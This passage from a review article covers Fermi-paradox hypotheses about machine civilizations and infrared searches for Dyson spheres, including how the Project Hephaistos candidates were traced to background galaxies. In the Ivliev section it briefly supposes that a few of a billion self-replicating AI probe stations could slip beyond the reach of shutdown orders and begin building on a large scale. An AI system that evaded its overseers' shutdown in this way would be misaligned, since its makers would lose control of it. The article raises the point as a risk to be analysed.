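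The proposal's weakest assumption is that anyone can build these machines. Dvali and Osmanov suggest making the black holes in high-energy particle collisions. That would be easier if nature contains many undiscovered kinds of particle, because gravity would then become strong at lower energies. Nobody knows how to read the stored information in practice. The objection that civilizations wouldn't all behave the same way matters less here, because Dvali and Osmanov propose something to search for and don't try to explain why the sky looks empty.

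### The cold edge of the Galaxy

A civilization that wanted more computation per joule could travel to where the universe is already colder instead of waiting for it to cool. Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, propose that machine-based civilizations drift towards the rim of the Galaxy. The paper starts from the historian Steven Dick's suggestion that most intelligence in the universe may be artificial, and that improving intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution.

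Far outside the disk, the starlight that warms solid objects weakens with the square of the distance R from the galactic centre. Their temperature therefore falls as 1/√R, and the computation available per joule rises as √R, until the objects are as cold as the cosmic microwave background. The rim also has fewer supernovae and fewer heavy elements. Ćirković and Bradbury count the shortage of heavy elements as an advantage, because stars make them by burning hydrogen that a civilization could have used more efficiently. But matter becomes scarcer farther out, so migrants should settle in a ring.

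Ćirković and Bradbury's own figures suggest that computers would gain little efficiency by moving outward through the galaxy, although the two expect a considerable gain beyond about 33,000 light years from the galactic centre. A dark object near the Sun is already at about 3.5 K, compared with 2.7 K in intergalactic space, so moving all the way out would increase the computation per joule by less than 30%. Even that gain would apply only to computers that hardly warm themselves. A Dyson swarm heated to 30 K by its own star would gain practically nothing.

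They predict that radio searches of nearby stars will keep failing, and recommend looking for infrared signs of engineering at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies. They say the most controversial of their eight assumptions is that all advanced civilizations will try to process information as efficiently as possible. They defend it by arguing that civilizations would want as much computing as they could get, whether they were devoted to pleasure or to achievement.

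This is only an incentive, so a faction could ignore it if it would rather have the nearest stars now than slightly better efficiency later. Ćirković and Bradbury reply that engineering on scales much larger than a planetary system will always be difficult and resource-intensive. They also compare advanced civilizations to city-states, which they say have been far more common in human history than empires, of which they count no more than about two dozen. But even if empires are rare, one may be enough to fill a galaxy.

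Their argument about simplicity is better. If a hundred civilizations had each destroyed themselves in a war, the silence would need a hundred separate causes, while a shared reason to migrate is a single cause. A shared cause does make similar behaviour more likely, but it would have to be very strong to leave no exceptions, and a gain of 30% is not strong enough.

### Burnout and deliberate levelling-off

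Civilizations might also be quiet because growth is dangerous. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that exponential growth may be unsustainable everywhere. Fast-growing civilizations would then collapse, and slow-growing ones would not have reached us yet.

A civilization would have to double in size less than once every 270 million years to leave the Galaxy unfilled after ten billion years. Growth of 0.001% a year, which almost anyone would call sustainable, is nearly 4,000 times too fast. The sustainability solution therefore requires growth to stop, not just slow down.

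Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, offer a reason why it might. They rely on research by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents, disease and total energy use in cities rise faster than population. If growth feeds on these gains, then for a large population N it follows roughly

dN/dt ∝ N^β

where β is about 1.2 for some of these measures. When β is greater than 1, the population would become infinite in a finite time. The city can't supply the resources for that, so it must either collapse or find an innovation that resets its growth. Each reset only postpones the next crisis, and the time between crises shrinks as

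t ∝ 1 / N^(β−1)

For β = 1.2, the interval halves each time the population grows 32-fold. Wong and Bartlett think a planet linked by the internet behaves like one huge city. They use the term "asymptotic burnout" for the point at which crises come faster than innovations. AI could bring that point closer, because exchanges between machines might raise β. If β exceeded 2, the intervals would add up to a finite total, so the civilization would have a fixed end date however inventive it was.

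The alternative is a "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilization recognizes the danger in time and gives up growth for stability. Wong and Bartlett expect neither outcome to be easy to see. According to *The Grass of the Universe* (2024), their hypothesis allows for survivors of a burnout but makes expansionist civilizations highly unlikely.

Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that civilizations need not follow the pattern seen in cities, which itself varies. In India, for example, crime rises more slowly than population, with an average exponent of 0.87. The collapses that Wong and Bartlett cite, such as Angkor's and Babylon's, were local, and successor states took over much of what remained. Governments can also learn from earlier crises, and Jackson and Criado-Perez expect AI to help them track dangerous growth. If continued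 growth has more than a negligible chance, the hypothesis doesn't explain the silence.

Expansion also weakens the mechanism. Cities grow this way because their inhabitants are in constant contact, but settlements around different stars would wait years for each reply. A burnout at home would not make distant settlements collapse too. Wong and Bartlett put the time to burnout at thousands to a hundred thousand years, depending on whether one counts from the start of writing, cities or language. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for sending probes to other galaxies needs only a few decades of construction, so a civilization could burn out while its probes kept spreading.

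A burnout could also be loud. The astronomer David Kipping proposes in his "Eschatian hypothesis" (described in Centauri Dreams) that the first civilization we detect is likely to be a loud, short-lived one near its end, because stable ones blend into the background.

### Technology that levels off

In Corbet's mundane universe, nobody has to give up growth, because technology stops improving at a level not far above ours. Corbet's evidence for a plateau is that scientific papers and patents have become less disruptive, Moore's law seems to be slowing, and Americans use less energy per person than in 1979. Corbet also doubts that understanding dark matter would lead to new machines the way understanding electricity did.

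These trends cover a few decades in one civilization, and more recent plans point the other way. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes SpaceX's proposal for up to a million data-centre satellites and its eventual goal of adding about a terawatt of computing in orbit each year. Each year's addition would equal about a twentieth of humanity's present power use. The company may never reach this commercial goal, but the plan relies on solar panels and radiators rather than new physics. A Dyson swarm could be built from the same components in much larger numbers.

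A physical limit would explain why no civilization builds Dyson spheres without assuming that they all behave alike. It wouldn't explain the absence of probes, because Corbet accepts that near-future technology may be enough to reach the nearest stars. In Corbet's account, boredom and fear stop civilizations from filling the Galaxy with probes, and these can vary between civilizations. Corbet suggests that this may be the weakest part of the argument.

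In Corbet's toy model, 100,000 civilizations are spread evenly through the Galaxy's disk, and each sends out probes until it has met 100 others. At a thousandth of the speed of light, this takes just under two million years and covers a region about 1,800 light years in radius, or 0.1% of the Galaxy. If every civilization did this, the explored regions would add up to a hundred times the Galaxy's volume, so the Solar System should lie inside about a hundred of them. Corbet says finding an alien artifact here would disprove the hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore requires either that most civilizations discover their neighbors by radio and never send probes, as Corbet suggests they might, or that the probes leave nothing behind.

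The radio version is testable. The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect a planet that leaks as much radio as the Earth from up to 650 light years away. At Corbet's density, about ten civilizations should be within that distance. If a thorough search found none, we could say with 95% confidence that the Galaxy has no more than about 28,000 civilizations with leakage like ours. Corbet's number would then be too high, unless older civilizations leak less than we do.

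### Expansion that uses little energy

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a June 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev, makes the most direct use of AI among these proposals. It concerns the point at which AI can run, repair and extend industry away from a civilization's home planet. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point. After that, he argues, sending small probes to other stars would take almost none of a civilization's resources.

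A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much as the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours. A civilization that launched one probe a year could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years in 10,000 years. The launches would take an average of 1.4 megawatts, less than one large wind turbine can produce. If each probe then built two or three more from local material, there could be a million to a billion stations within a few million years.

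The probes would serve as backups, archives and observatories. Ivliev's condition for sending them is

pV > c

where p is the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything in one place, V is the value of surviving it, and c is the cost. This is also an answer to Smart. A civilization could do nearly all of its computing at home and still send a few backups elsewhere, because any single location can be destroyed. The astronomer Sergey Popov had argued in May 2026 that rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire built for prestige. Ivliev agrees, but thinks that the same AI would still want insurance.

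Despite its name, the proposal explains why we see nobody by the rarity of civilizations that can spread through space, not by quiet expansion. If an old civilization near us had sent quiet probes, they should have reached the Solar System long ago. Ivliev concludes that probably no such civilization ever arose within reach, because getting safely to autonomous industry in space is rare. That rarity is also the reply to the objection from uniform behaviour. The proposal therefore relies on an ordinary Great Filter, placed just before a civilization's machines can spread.

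The proposal's claim that civilizations stay quiet is more vulnerable. Ivliev argues that civilizations can't all refuse to expand, because their values differ and a small minority would be enough to start. The same reasoning applies to staying quiet after they expand. Each station is an AI that can build more of itself, and the plan relies on the home civilization keeping the power to shut it down, although an order could take a century to arrive. If each of a billion stations had a one-in-a-billion chance of starting to build on a large scale, there would be only a 37% chance that none did.

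### Which proposals a telescope could refute

A single confirmed Dyson sphere or powerful beacon would refute Corbet's hypothesis, as Corbet accepts. A Dyson sphere would also count heavily against Wong and Bartlett's hypothesis, because its builders would have kept growing until they used the power of a star. It would be weaker evidence against transcension, since Smart allows for some brief engineering by immature civilizations. Ćirković and Bradbury even recommend searching for Dyson spheres, though the location of one in the inner Galaxy would not fit their hypothesis.

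A search that finds nothing is a weaker test, and it is possible only when a proposal gives a place to look. If sensitive infrared observations of the edges of many spiral galaxies showed that large engineering projects are rare there, the migration hypothesis would have little support. IceCube could set an upper limit on the number of civilizations that run hot black-hole computers, but not on the number that use large, cold ones. Ivliev's probes would be too small to see around other stars, so the best test is a search for artifacts in the Solar System.

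Even if astronomers found fewer living planets in the inner Galaxy, as Smart predicts, the pattern would be hard to interpret. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are more common there and could produce the same pattern without any civilization transcending. Homeostatic awakening is even harder to test, because a civilization that has stopped growing might use no more energy than we do, and from a distance its planet could look like one without technology.

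## Searches for Dyson spheres around stars in the Milky Way

A civilization that has stopped growing may be undetectable from Earth, but one that captures a large share of its star's light should show up in existing infrared surveys. The largest search for partial Dyson spheres, Project Hephaistos, chose seven candidates from five million stars. Later observations showed that three are ordinary stars with distant galaxies behind them, and the same explanation probably applies to most of the others. The project's papers do not discuss AI, although two mention computing as something a Dyson sphere might power.

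### The IRAS searches

The Infrared Astronomical Satellite (IRAS) surveyed the sky in 1983 and catalogued about 250,000 sources. Slysh and several other astronomers searched this catalogue, mostly for complete spheres, which would hide their stars and look like isolated warm objects. Carrigan published the last search of this kind in 2009. According to *Project Hephaistos I* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2022), Carrigan concluded that fewer than one in 10,000 IRAS sources had the smooth spectrum of a single warm body at 150 to 500 K. Carrigan also examined more detailed spectra of about 11,000 sources and found 16 "somewhat interesting" ones, none of them compelling.

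These figures give the share of infrared sources that might be Dyson spheres, not the share of stars, because the catalogue leaves out stars too faint for IRAS to detect. To set a limit on the share of stars with Dyson spheres, astronomers need infrared measurements of stars chosen by their visible light.

Two later space telescopes, Gaia and the Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE), made this possible. Gaia has measured the visible brightness and distance of more than a billion stars, and WISE mapped the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 microns. Astronomers need the distances because a swarm dims its star in visible light, and without a distance they could not tell a dimmed star from one that was farther away.

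### Counting the stars that could have swarms

The first Hephaistos paper uses the simple form of the AGENT balance, in which all the starlight a swarm absorbs comes out as heat, at a single temperature between 100 and 1,000 K. Suazo and colleagues applied this model to ordinary stars to see how a swarm would change their colours, then counted the real stars whose colours were shifted at least that far in all four WISE bands.

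They did not try to explain the matching stars. Their upper limit treats every match as a possible Dyson sphere, so it is simply the share of stars that match. These are the limits for swarms at 300 K:

| Stars within | Number of stars | 10% covered | 50% covered | 90% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 parsecs (330 light years) | 270,000 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 300 parsecs | 5.2 million | 1 in 21 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 12,000 |
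| 1,000 parsecs | 59 million | 1 in 8 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 5,000 parsecs | 290 million | 1 in 6 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 1,200 |

If no star within 100 parsecs had matched, the 3/N rule would give a limit of about 1 in 90,000. Only about five stars match swarms that are 90% complete, so the limit for those swarms is not much weaker than that. Roughly 1,750 stars match swarms that are 10% complete, which makes the limit for them nearly 600 times weaker than if none had matched.

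The limits also get weaker as the sample grows, whereas in a search that finds nothing they would get stronger. Dusty young stars are one of the main reasons. A newborn star has a cocoon or disk of dust that absorbs its light and re-emits it as infrared, just as a swarm would. All the Galaxy's large star-forming regions are more than 100 parsecs away, so only the larger samples include them.

Distance causes two other problems. Gaia can detect many faraway stars that are too faint for WISE. A WISE non-detection shows only that any infrared excess is below the detection limit, which may still leave room for a swarm. Distance estimates are also less certain for stars farther away, so a very luminous object far outside the sample, even a quasar, can be mistaken for a nearby star with unusual colours.

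A swarm also changes a red star's colour less than a blue star's, because red stars already give off a larger share of their light in the infrared. Swarms that cover less than about 1% of a star change its appearance too little for the search to set a useful limit at any temperature. For swarms more than about 75% complete, the upper limit is below 1 in 10,000 stars within 100 parsecs at every temperature the paper covers.

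### From five million stars to seven

Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos II*, tried to remove the natural lookalikes. They added model swarms to the measured light of 265 ordinary stars, which gave them 220,745 combinations, and compared the real stars with these. Several further filters followed:

| Requirement | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within 300 parsecs | about 5 million |
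| Detected by WISE at both 12 and 22 microns | about 320,000 |
| Close match to a model star with a swarm | 11,243 |
| No surrounding nebula, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No signs of youth, a companion star or an extended shape | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at both 12 and 22 microns | 368 |
| No problem visible in the images | 7 |

The team trained the neural network on 960 WISE images that they had sorted by eye, and it classified about 95% of a test set correctly. To find young stars, they looked for changes in brightness and for H-alpha, a red line of light that hydrogen emits as it falls onto a growing star. These checks can also discard real swarms, because if some of the panels were large enough to make the star flicker as they passed in front of it, the team would have rejected the star as too young.

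The last step removed 361 of the 368 remaining stars. For 328 of those removed, WISE had blended the star's light with a neighbour's. WISE blurs a point of light to about 6 arcseconds across at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds at 22 microns. (One arcsecond is the width of a small coin seen from four kilometres away.) Many blends were easy to recognise because sharper visible-light images showed the neighbour. A neighbour that gave off almost no visible light would have been much harder to spot.

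All seven remaining candidates, labelled A to G, are red dwarfs between about 470 and 900 light years away. The Dyson swarm models that best fit the data have temperatures of about 100 to 275 K and cover 7% to 17% of the star. Suazo and colleagues wrote that it was "definitely premature" to conclude that the infrared came from Dyson spheres.

### Dusty disks

The most obvious natural explanation was a debris disk, the dust that collisions between asteroids or comets leave around a mature star. The Hephaistos model of a partial swarm is mathematically identical to a standard model of a thin debris disk, in which the covering fraction is the share of starlight that the dust absorbs. Astronomers therefore cannot tell the two apart from brightness measurements at a few wavelengths.

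However, if the candidates are disks, they are very unusual ones. Ordinary debris disks have temperatures of about 10 to 100 K and re-emit less than 1% of their star's light. Astronomers know of "extreme debris disks" that re-emit more, perhaps the result of collisions between young planets, but nearly all surround stars more like the Sun. According to *Project Hephaistos IV* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026), the only ones known around red dwarfs belong to stars that emit H-alpha.

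In *Project Hephaistos III*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) looked for that emission with the Nordic Optical Telescope on La Palma. They took spectra of candidates A and D, and of three stars, labelled H, I and J, whose WISE signals had been too weak for the main list. Four of the five show no H-alpha emission. Candidate I shows a little, slightly more than an ordinary red dwarf the team observed for comparison and far less than a star still gathering gas.

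All ten stars also have normal masses, sizes and surface gravities for mature red dwarfs. Their infrared colours are closest to those of transitional disks, which are young disks that have started to clear from the inside, but the stars show none of the usual signs of youth. Korn and colleagues could not confirm the stars' ages from their rotation because the available brightness records were too short.

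The disk explanation therefore requires a kind of disk that nobody has seen around a red dwarf. But the infrared might come from something far away from the stars, so the problem with disks does not necessarily make a Dyson sphere more likely.

### Radio sources and displaced infrared light

Within weeks of the second paper, Ren, Garrett and Siemion checked the seven candidates' positions against radio surveys in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024). They found radio sources about 4.9 arcseconds from A, 0.4 from B and 5.0 from G. Only about 0.5% of red dwarfs in one sample that Zackrisson and colleagues cite have detectable, persistent radio emission, so it would be remarkable if three of the seven stars did. Galaxies with active black holes at their centres are a more likely source.

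Ren, Garrett and Siemion suspected a rare type of galaxy known as a hot dust-obscured galaxy, or hot DOG. The black hole in such a galaxy heats gas until it shines brightly, but thick dust absorbs the light and re-emits it as infrared, much as a Dyson sphere would. If one of these galaxies lies behind a red dwarf, the star supplies the visible and near-infrared light and the galaxy supplies the light at 12 and 22 microns. WISE blends the two into what looks like a star with a warm swarm.

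The same three astronomers then observed G with networks of radio telescopes, which produce much sharper images. They reported in 2025 that its radio source was an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star, and that the long-wavelength infrared also came from the galaxy. They detected no radio waves from the star itself.

In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (July 2026), Ren, Garrett and colleagues applied the infrared part of this test to the other stars. If a star produces all the infrared light, the light should be centred on the star at every wavelength. If a galaxy contributes most of the light at long wavelengths, the centre should shift towards the galaxy at those wavelengths.

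The team had to allow for the stars' movement across the sky. A, for example, moves an arcsecond in about 11 years. With that correction and sharper radio maps, the average distance between A and its radio source fell to about 1.3 arcseconds, while the distance for B rose to about 2.6.

The results were clearest for B and C. At 12 microns, the centre of B's light is 2.7 arcseconds from the star but 0.5 arcseconds from the radio source. The centre of C's light is 3.8 arcseconds from the star but 0.4 arcseconds from a faint object in deep near-infrared images. The survey catalogue lists a 90% probability that this object is a galaxy.

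The shifts alone would not be convincing. Ren and colleagues repeated the measurement on 155 other red dwarfs and found that C's shift was not unusual. Only B's shift at 4.6 microns stood out, at about 2.5 standard deviations, and that figure is very uncertain. But the comparison may understate how unusual the shifts are, because some of the comparison stars may be blends as well. The team chose stars with signals at both 12 and 22 microns, which fewer than 1% of the red dwarfs in their starting sample had. The better evidence is that the displaced light coincides with a second object that astronomers found independently.

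For A, the radio source is almost directly behind the star, so the infrared centre would hardly move even if the galaxy explanation were right. H and J have faint objects nearby that could contribute, though neither object lies where the 12-micron light is centred. Ren and colleagues found no good evidence of contamination for D, E, F or I. The lack of radio sources near those four is weak evidence against galaxies, because the team found radio detections for only 12 of the 144 known hot DOGs it checked.

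### The Webb observations of D and E

The James Webb Space Telescope observed D and E in July and September 2025. Its images are sharp enough to show a second object about one arcsecond from each star. At 5.6 microns, each star supplies around 80% of the light. At 15 microns, the star supplies only about 2% for D and 10% for E, and the second object supplies the rest.

A swarm with the properties fitted in the earlier papers would be within about one AU of its star. At these stars' distances from Earth, it would appear less than 0.01 arcseconds across, more than ten times too small for Webb to resolve. Webb would have shown either a swarm or an extreme debris disk as a single point.

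The spectra confirm that the second objects are galaxies. D's neighbour has a redshift of 0.922 and E's has a redshift of 0.410, so their light left them roughly 7.5 and 4.5 billion years ago. D's neighbour looks like a hot dust-obscured galaxy (hot DOG). E's is larger and clumpier, and its spectrum suggests that it is a dusty galaxy rapidly forming stars, with no strong sign of an active black hole.

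Zackrisson and colleagues also looked for remaining infrared excess at the stars themselves and found none. The test was more direct for D, because a bright clump in the other galaxy lies over E and they had to infer that star's light at 10 and 15 microns from a model. However, WISE recorded about three times as much light from E at 22 microns as expected from Webb's spectrum. The team thinks Webb's smaller measuring area may have missed part of the galaxy, or the background correction may have been inaccurate.

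All ten stars now stand as follows. The first seven are the original candidates, and the fitted values are those that Korn and colleagues list:

| Star | Fitted swarm | Evidence of another source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K, 8% | Radio source about 1.3 arcseconds away | Probably a galaxy; included in the Webb programme |
| B | 275 K, 7% | Radio source where the infrared is centred | Very probably a galaxy |
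| C | 187 K, 14% | Likely galaxy where the infrared is centred | Very probably a galaxy |
| D | 178 K, 16% | Galaxy in Webb images and spectra | Ruled out |
| E | 180 K, 8% | Galaxy in Webb images and spectra | Ruled out |
| F | 176 K, 17% | None found | Unexplained; not in the Webb programme |
| G | 100 K, 13% | Active galaxy in sharp radio images | Ruled out |
| H | 130 K, 10% | Faint object about 5 arcseconds away | Unclear; weak signal |
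| I | 99 K, 15% | None found | Unexplained; weak signal, not in the Webb programme |
| J | 114 K, 6% | Two faint objects 3 to 5 arcseconds away | Unclear; weak signal |

(The first version of the second paper gave F a much smaller swarm, covering 3% at 137 K.)

F is now the only one of the original seven with no sign of a background source. But D and E also showed no sign of one before Webb observed them, so the lack of a visible galaxy near F is weak evidence that none is there. Korn and colleagues call red background galaxies the leading hypothesis for all ten stars.

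### The error in the contamination estimate

Suazo and colleagues had considered background galaxies in 2024 and expected them to account for only about two of the seven candidates. They began by counting WISE galaxies with suitable brightness and infrared colours, and found about 15,000 per steradian (the whole sky is 12.6 steradians). A circle with a radius of 3.25 arcseconds, about half the width of WISE's blur at 12 microns, covers 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ steradians. The chance of finding such a galaxy that close to a given star is therefore

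15,000 × 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵

Suazo and colleagues then multiplied by the number of stars with clear signals at both 12 and 22 microns, roughly 200,000, because only those could become candidates. This gives about two cases. Using all five million stars would have given about 60.

Using the smaller number, 200,000, assumes that the stars themselves produced the 22-micron signals. A red dwarf hundreds of light years away is usually too faint for WISE to detect at that wavelength, but if a bright infrared galaxy lies behind it, WISE detects their combined light and the star is counted among the 200,000. The mistake is like using the rate of broken bones in the general population to estimate how many patients in a fracture clinic have them.

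Zackrisson and colleagues also think 60 is wrong. The original count included many galaxies that other steps would have excluded, either because they are visible in sharper images or because their light combined with the star's would not look like that of a star with a swarm. A proper estimate would count only compact galaxies that are extremely faint in visible light and bright at 12 and 22 microns.

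Nobody has measured that number at the faint levels that matter here, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to produce seven cases. Five million circles with a radius of 3.25 arcseconds cover about 13 square degrees, so there would have to be about 0.5 suitable galaxies per square degree. If all seven were within one arcsecond of their stars, as in D and E, there would have to be about six per square degree.

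Published counts of hot DOGs are much lower, at 0.032 per square degree for distant ones (redshifts of 2 to 4) and 0.0024 for nearer ones (redshifts below 0.5). But these surveys counted brighter galaxies. Most of the candidates are about one magnitude (a factor of 2.5) fainter at 12 microns than the limit of the first survey, and Zackrisson and colleagues think the number of galaxies could plausibly rise tenfold over that range.

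A tenfold increase would give about 0.3 per square degree, which is close to the density needed for the wider circles but well below that needed for the one-arcsecond circles. Other kinds of galaxy may make up the difference, since E's neighbour does not seem to be a typical hot DOG. According to Ren and colleagues, however, the astronomer Andrew Blain had estimated in 2024 that hot DOGs were common enough to explain all seven candidates.

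Zackrisson and colleagues recommend that future searches measure shifts in the infrared centre early, although they note that this would not have caught D. Better telescopes may help only partly. The proposed PRIMA mission would survey up to a quarter of the sky at longer wavelengths, but it would still blur points to about 5 arcseconds. Another proposed mission, GREX-PLUS, would be sharp enough at 5 to 8 microns to separate many of these pairs, but a swarm at 180 K gives off little of its heat at those wavelengths. Astronomers would probably still need Webb to check the best candidates one at a time.

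### What the star searches limit and what they miss

The strongest result is that at most about one star in 56,000 within 100 parsecs of the Sun has a 300 K swarm that captures 90% of the star's light. This is strong evidence against an expansionist civilization that has enclosed most of the stars around us. It is weaker evidence against builders scattered across the galaxy, because if our neighbourhood is typical of a galaxy with 100 billion stars, the limit still allows nearly two million such swarms.

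Suazo and colleagues did not derive an upper limit from their second search. Their filters would have rejected a real swarm if its star had a visible neighbour, lay in front of a nebula or was too faint for WISE at 22 microns. So even if every candidate proves to be a galaxy, the N in the 3/N rule should be smaller than five million, and the limit would be weaker than one star in 1.7 million. To find N, the team would have to test the filters on artificial swarms, as Curtis and colleagues did.

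A swarm that caught 1% of the Sun's light would collect nearly 200 billion times as much power as humanity uses, but the Hephaistos limits barely constrain swarms of that size. An AI civilization could therefore have far more energy than its makers ever did, and its star could still look ordinary in these surveys.

The models don't cover swarms colder than 100 K, such as Garrett's haloes. The searches also leave out white dwarfs, black holes and other unusual hosts, and assume that the panels absorb light instead of reflecting it.

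Both Hephaistos searches would also miss a complete swarm, because they start with stars that Gaia can see and a complete swarm would let no visible light escape. Wright expects swarms to let some light through, in which case Gaia could still see many of the nearby ones. If a swarm blocked all the light, WISE might still detect its heat, but astronomers would see only a warm point with no visible star or measured distance, and could easily mistake it for a dusty galaxy.

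## Searches for waste heat from whole galaxies

Even after the star searches, a galaxy like ours could contain nearly two million almost complete swarms. A civilization that had enclosed most of its galaxy's stars would be much easier to find, because its swarms would together emit about 4 × 10³⁷ watts of heat. Existing telescopes can measure that much infrared light from galaxies hundreds of millions of light years away. Each galaxy is also a separate test of whether civilizations expand. Settlers could cross a galaxy in a small fraction of its lifetime, so nearly every galaxy should be either unsettled or fully settled.

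No search has found a convincing candidate. How much that rules out depends mainly on how the searchers dealt with dust.

### Dust, starbursts and active black holes

Dust can look like swarms in whole galaxies as well as around single stars. Wright, Griffith and colleagues fitted the WISE measurements of an ordinary spiral galaxy with a model that contained only old stars and waste heat. The fit was essentially perfect with 20% of the starlight re-emitted as waste heat at 200 K, although that infrared light actually came from dust.

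Starburst galaxies, which form stars unusually fast, are dustier still. The most extreme can look like galaxies in which swarms capture 40% of the light. Active black holes wrapped in dust, like those behind some of the Hephaistos candidates, can be mistaken for swarms too. Wright, Griffith and colleagues briefly consider whether these black holes could be alien engines. They argue against it because engines should become more common as civilizations spread, whereas active black holes were most common early in the universe's history.

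Astronomers can tell dust from swarms if they have enough data. Most interstellar dust is at 15 to 50 K and emits mainly in the far infrared. A dusty galaxy should therefore be around a hundred times brighter in the far infrared than a galaxy full of 300 K swarms that is equally bright in the mid-infrared. Dust also leaves bumps and dips in the spectrum at particular wavelengths, while a swarm's spectrum should be smooth. The easiest galaxies to check are old ellipticals with hardly any dust, where waste heat would be noticeable even if it were only a few percent of the starlight.

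### From 163 galaxies to 100,000

The first search, by James Annis in 1999, looked for missing starlight rather than infrared waste heat. A spiral galaxy's rotation speed roughly indicates how much light it gives off, so a galaxy with most of its stars enclosed would look too faint for its rotation. Annis checked 57 spirals this way, along with 106 ellipticals, and found none missing more than 75% of its light. By the 3/N rule, at most about 1.8% of such galaxies could be missing that much. Wright, Griffith and colleagues point out that the sample was biased, because astronomers had to measure each spiral's rotation from its visible light. A galaxy with nearly all of its stars enclosed would have been left out.

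In *The Reddest Extended Sources in WISE*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) searched about 100,000 galaxies for waste heat as part of the Ĝ survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies). They justify looking for whole galaxies of Dyson swarms by arguing that anyone who can build a Dyson sphere can probably travel between stars. Our solar panels would need about 10¹⁷ times their present area to enclose the Sun, but our most distant probes have to go only a few thousand times farther to reach the nearest star.

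The team inspected images of nearly 76,000 sources by eye to remove artefacts. No galaxy could have been turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 could have been turning more than half. These are upper limits because the team used a model without dust and so counted all the natural infrared as waste heat. The galaxy with the highest value, NGC 4418, has an active black hole, and another near the top, Arp 220, is the best-known nearby starburst. For a civilization that left the starlight alone and used another source of energy, the 85% limit corresponds to a power supply of 5.7 times the galaxy's starlight.

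Radio surveys have found clouds of hydrogen that seem to contain no stars, which is how a fully enclosed galaxy might look in visible light. Griffith and colleagues also examined 1,732 radio sources and found none that was bright in the mid-infrared and dark in visible light, as a galaxy of warm swarms would be.

The other kind was red spirals, which seem to lack young, massive stars. A civilization might prevent such stars from forming to avoid supernovae, and the sleepers in the aestivation hypothesis might do something similar to save matter. Five of these spirals give off more mid-infrared light than a galaxy without young stars should, equivalent to 17% to 26% of their starlight. Griffith and colleagues called them some of their best candidates, but dust inside the galaxies would explain the light equally well.

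Garrett tested 93 little-studied sources from the survey by comparing their radio and mid-infrared brightness. In ordinary galaxies, the two rise together because the formation of massive stars produces both. Swarms would add infrared without adding radio waves. According to Centauri Dreams, the sources followed the usual relation, and Garrett concluded that galaxy-wide civilizations "basically don't exist in the local Universe". The test is good evidence that swarms do not produce most of the infrared from these galaxies, but much weaker evidence against swarms that add only a little to the infrared from dust.

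### Galaxies wrapped in cold screens

All the infrared searches assumed that the swarms were warm. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki 2016) argues that warm swarms may be the wrong thing to look for, because habitable swarms could take too much material. A shell of habitats with walls as heavy as a building's, at one tonne per square metre, would need 60 Earth masses around the Sun. But most of a galaxy's light comes from a few very bright stars, and around a bright red giant the shell could need as much mass as the star itself, most of it in elements heavier than the hydrogen and helium that stars are made of.

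Thin solar collectors would avoid this problem, but they would also remove the reason to keep the structure at a comfortable temperature. Lacki therefore considers a "blackbox", a galaxy filled with so much artificial dust that no starlight escapes. The grains would contain microscopic computers and work as tiny antennas, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, so a galaxy's own heavy elements would be enough to make them. Lacki argues that artificial intelligences might live in the dust, since machines tolerate cold better than living things do, and that a machine society could turn its galaxy into a blackbox without having set out to rebuild it.

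A screen with a radius of 65,000 light years around the Milky Way would have so much surface area that it would settle at about 3.5 K, less than a degree above the cosmic microwave background. It could extract only about 6% more work from the same starlight than swarms at 300 K could, but by Landauer's limit each joule would allow about 85 times as many bit erasures.

Although the screen would be cold, it would be easy to find. The Planck satellite was built to measure tiny temperature differences in the microwave background, and a blackbox would appear as a spot slightly warmer than its surroundings. Lacki searched Planck's catalogue of sources at 100 gigahertz and found none with the right spectrum. That rules out blackboxes as luminous as the Milky Way within about 2.3 billion light years, a region with some three million galaxies. It also rules out wrapped clusters of galaxies much farther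 away. A closer analysis of the same catalogue could cover 30 million galaxies.

Lacki concludes that galaxy-wide societies are so rare that there are essentially none in the observable universe, but the search alone does not show this. For three million galaxies, the 3/N rule gives an upper limit of one in a million, which would allow up to 100,000 blackboxes among 100 billion galaxies. The limit also applies only to galaxies completely enclosed by a cold screen, not to warm swarms or screens that let much of the starlight through.

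In a later paper, *Sunscreen* (2018), Lacki considers civilizations that enclose only some of their galaxy's stars. They might choose the faint ones, which are the most numerous and last the longest, and they would then be much harder to find. Stars brighter than the Sun supply about 97% of the light in our part of the Galaxy, according to figures in the 2016 paper. A civilization could therefore enclose every star fainter than the Sun, the great majority of stars, and capture only about 3% of the starlight.

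### A ceiling on the heat from 19,617 galaxies

In 2026 two teams tried to reach much smaller covering fractions. Huang and colleagues took 19,617 galaxies, typically about 280 million light years away, and calculated how much waste heat each could be giving off if all of its mid-infrared light came from swarms. They did not try to separate waste heat from dust.

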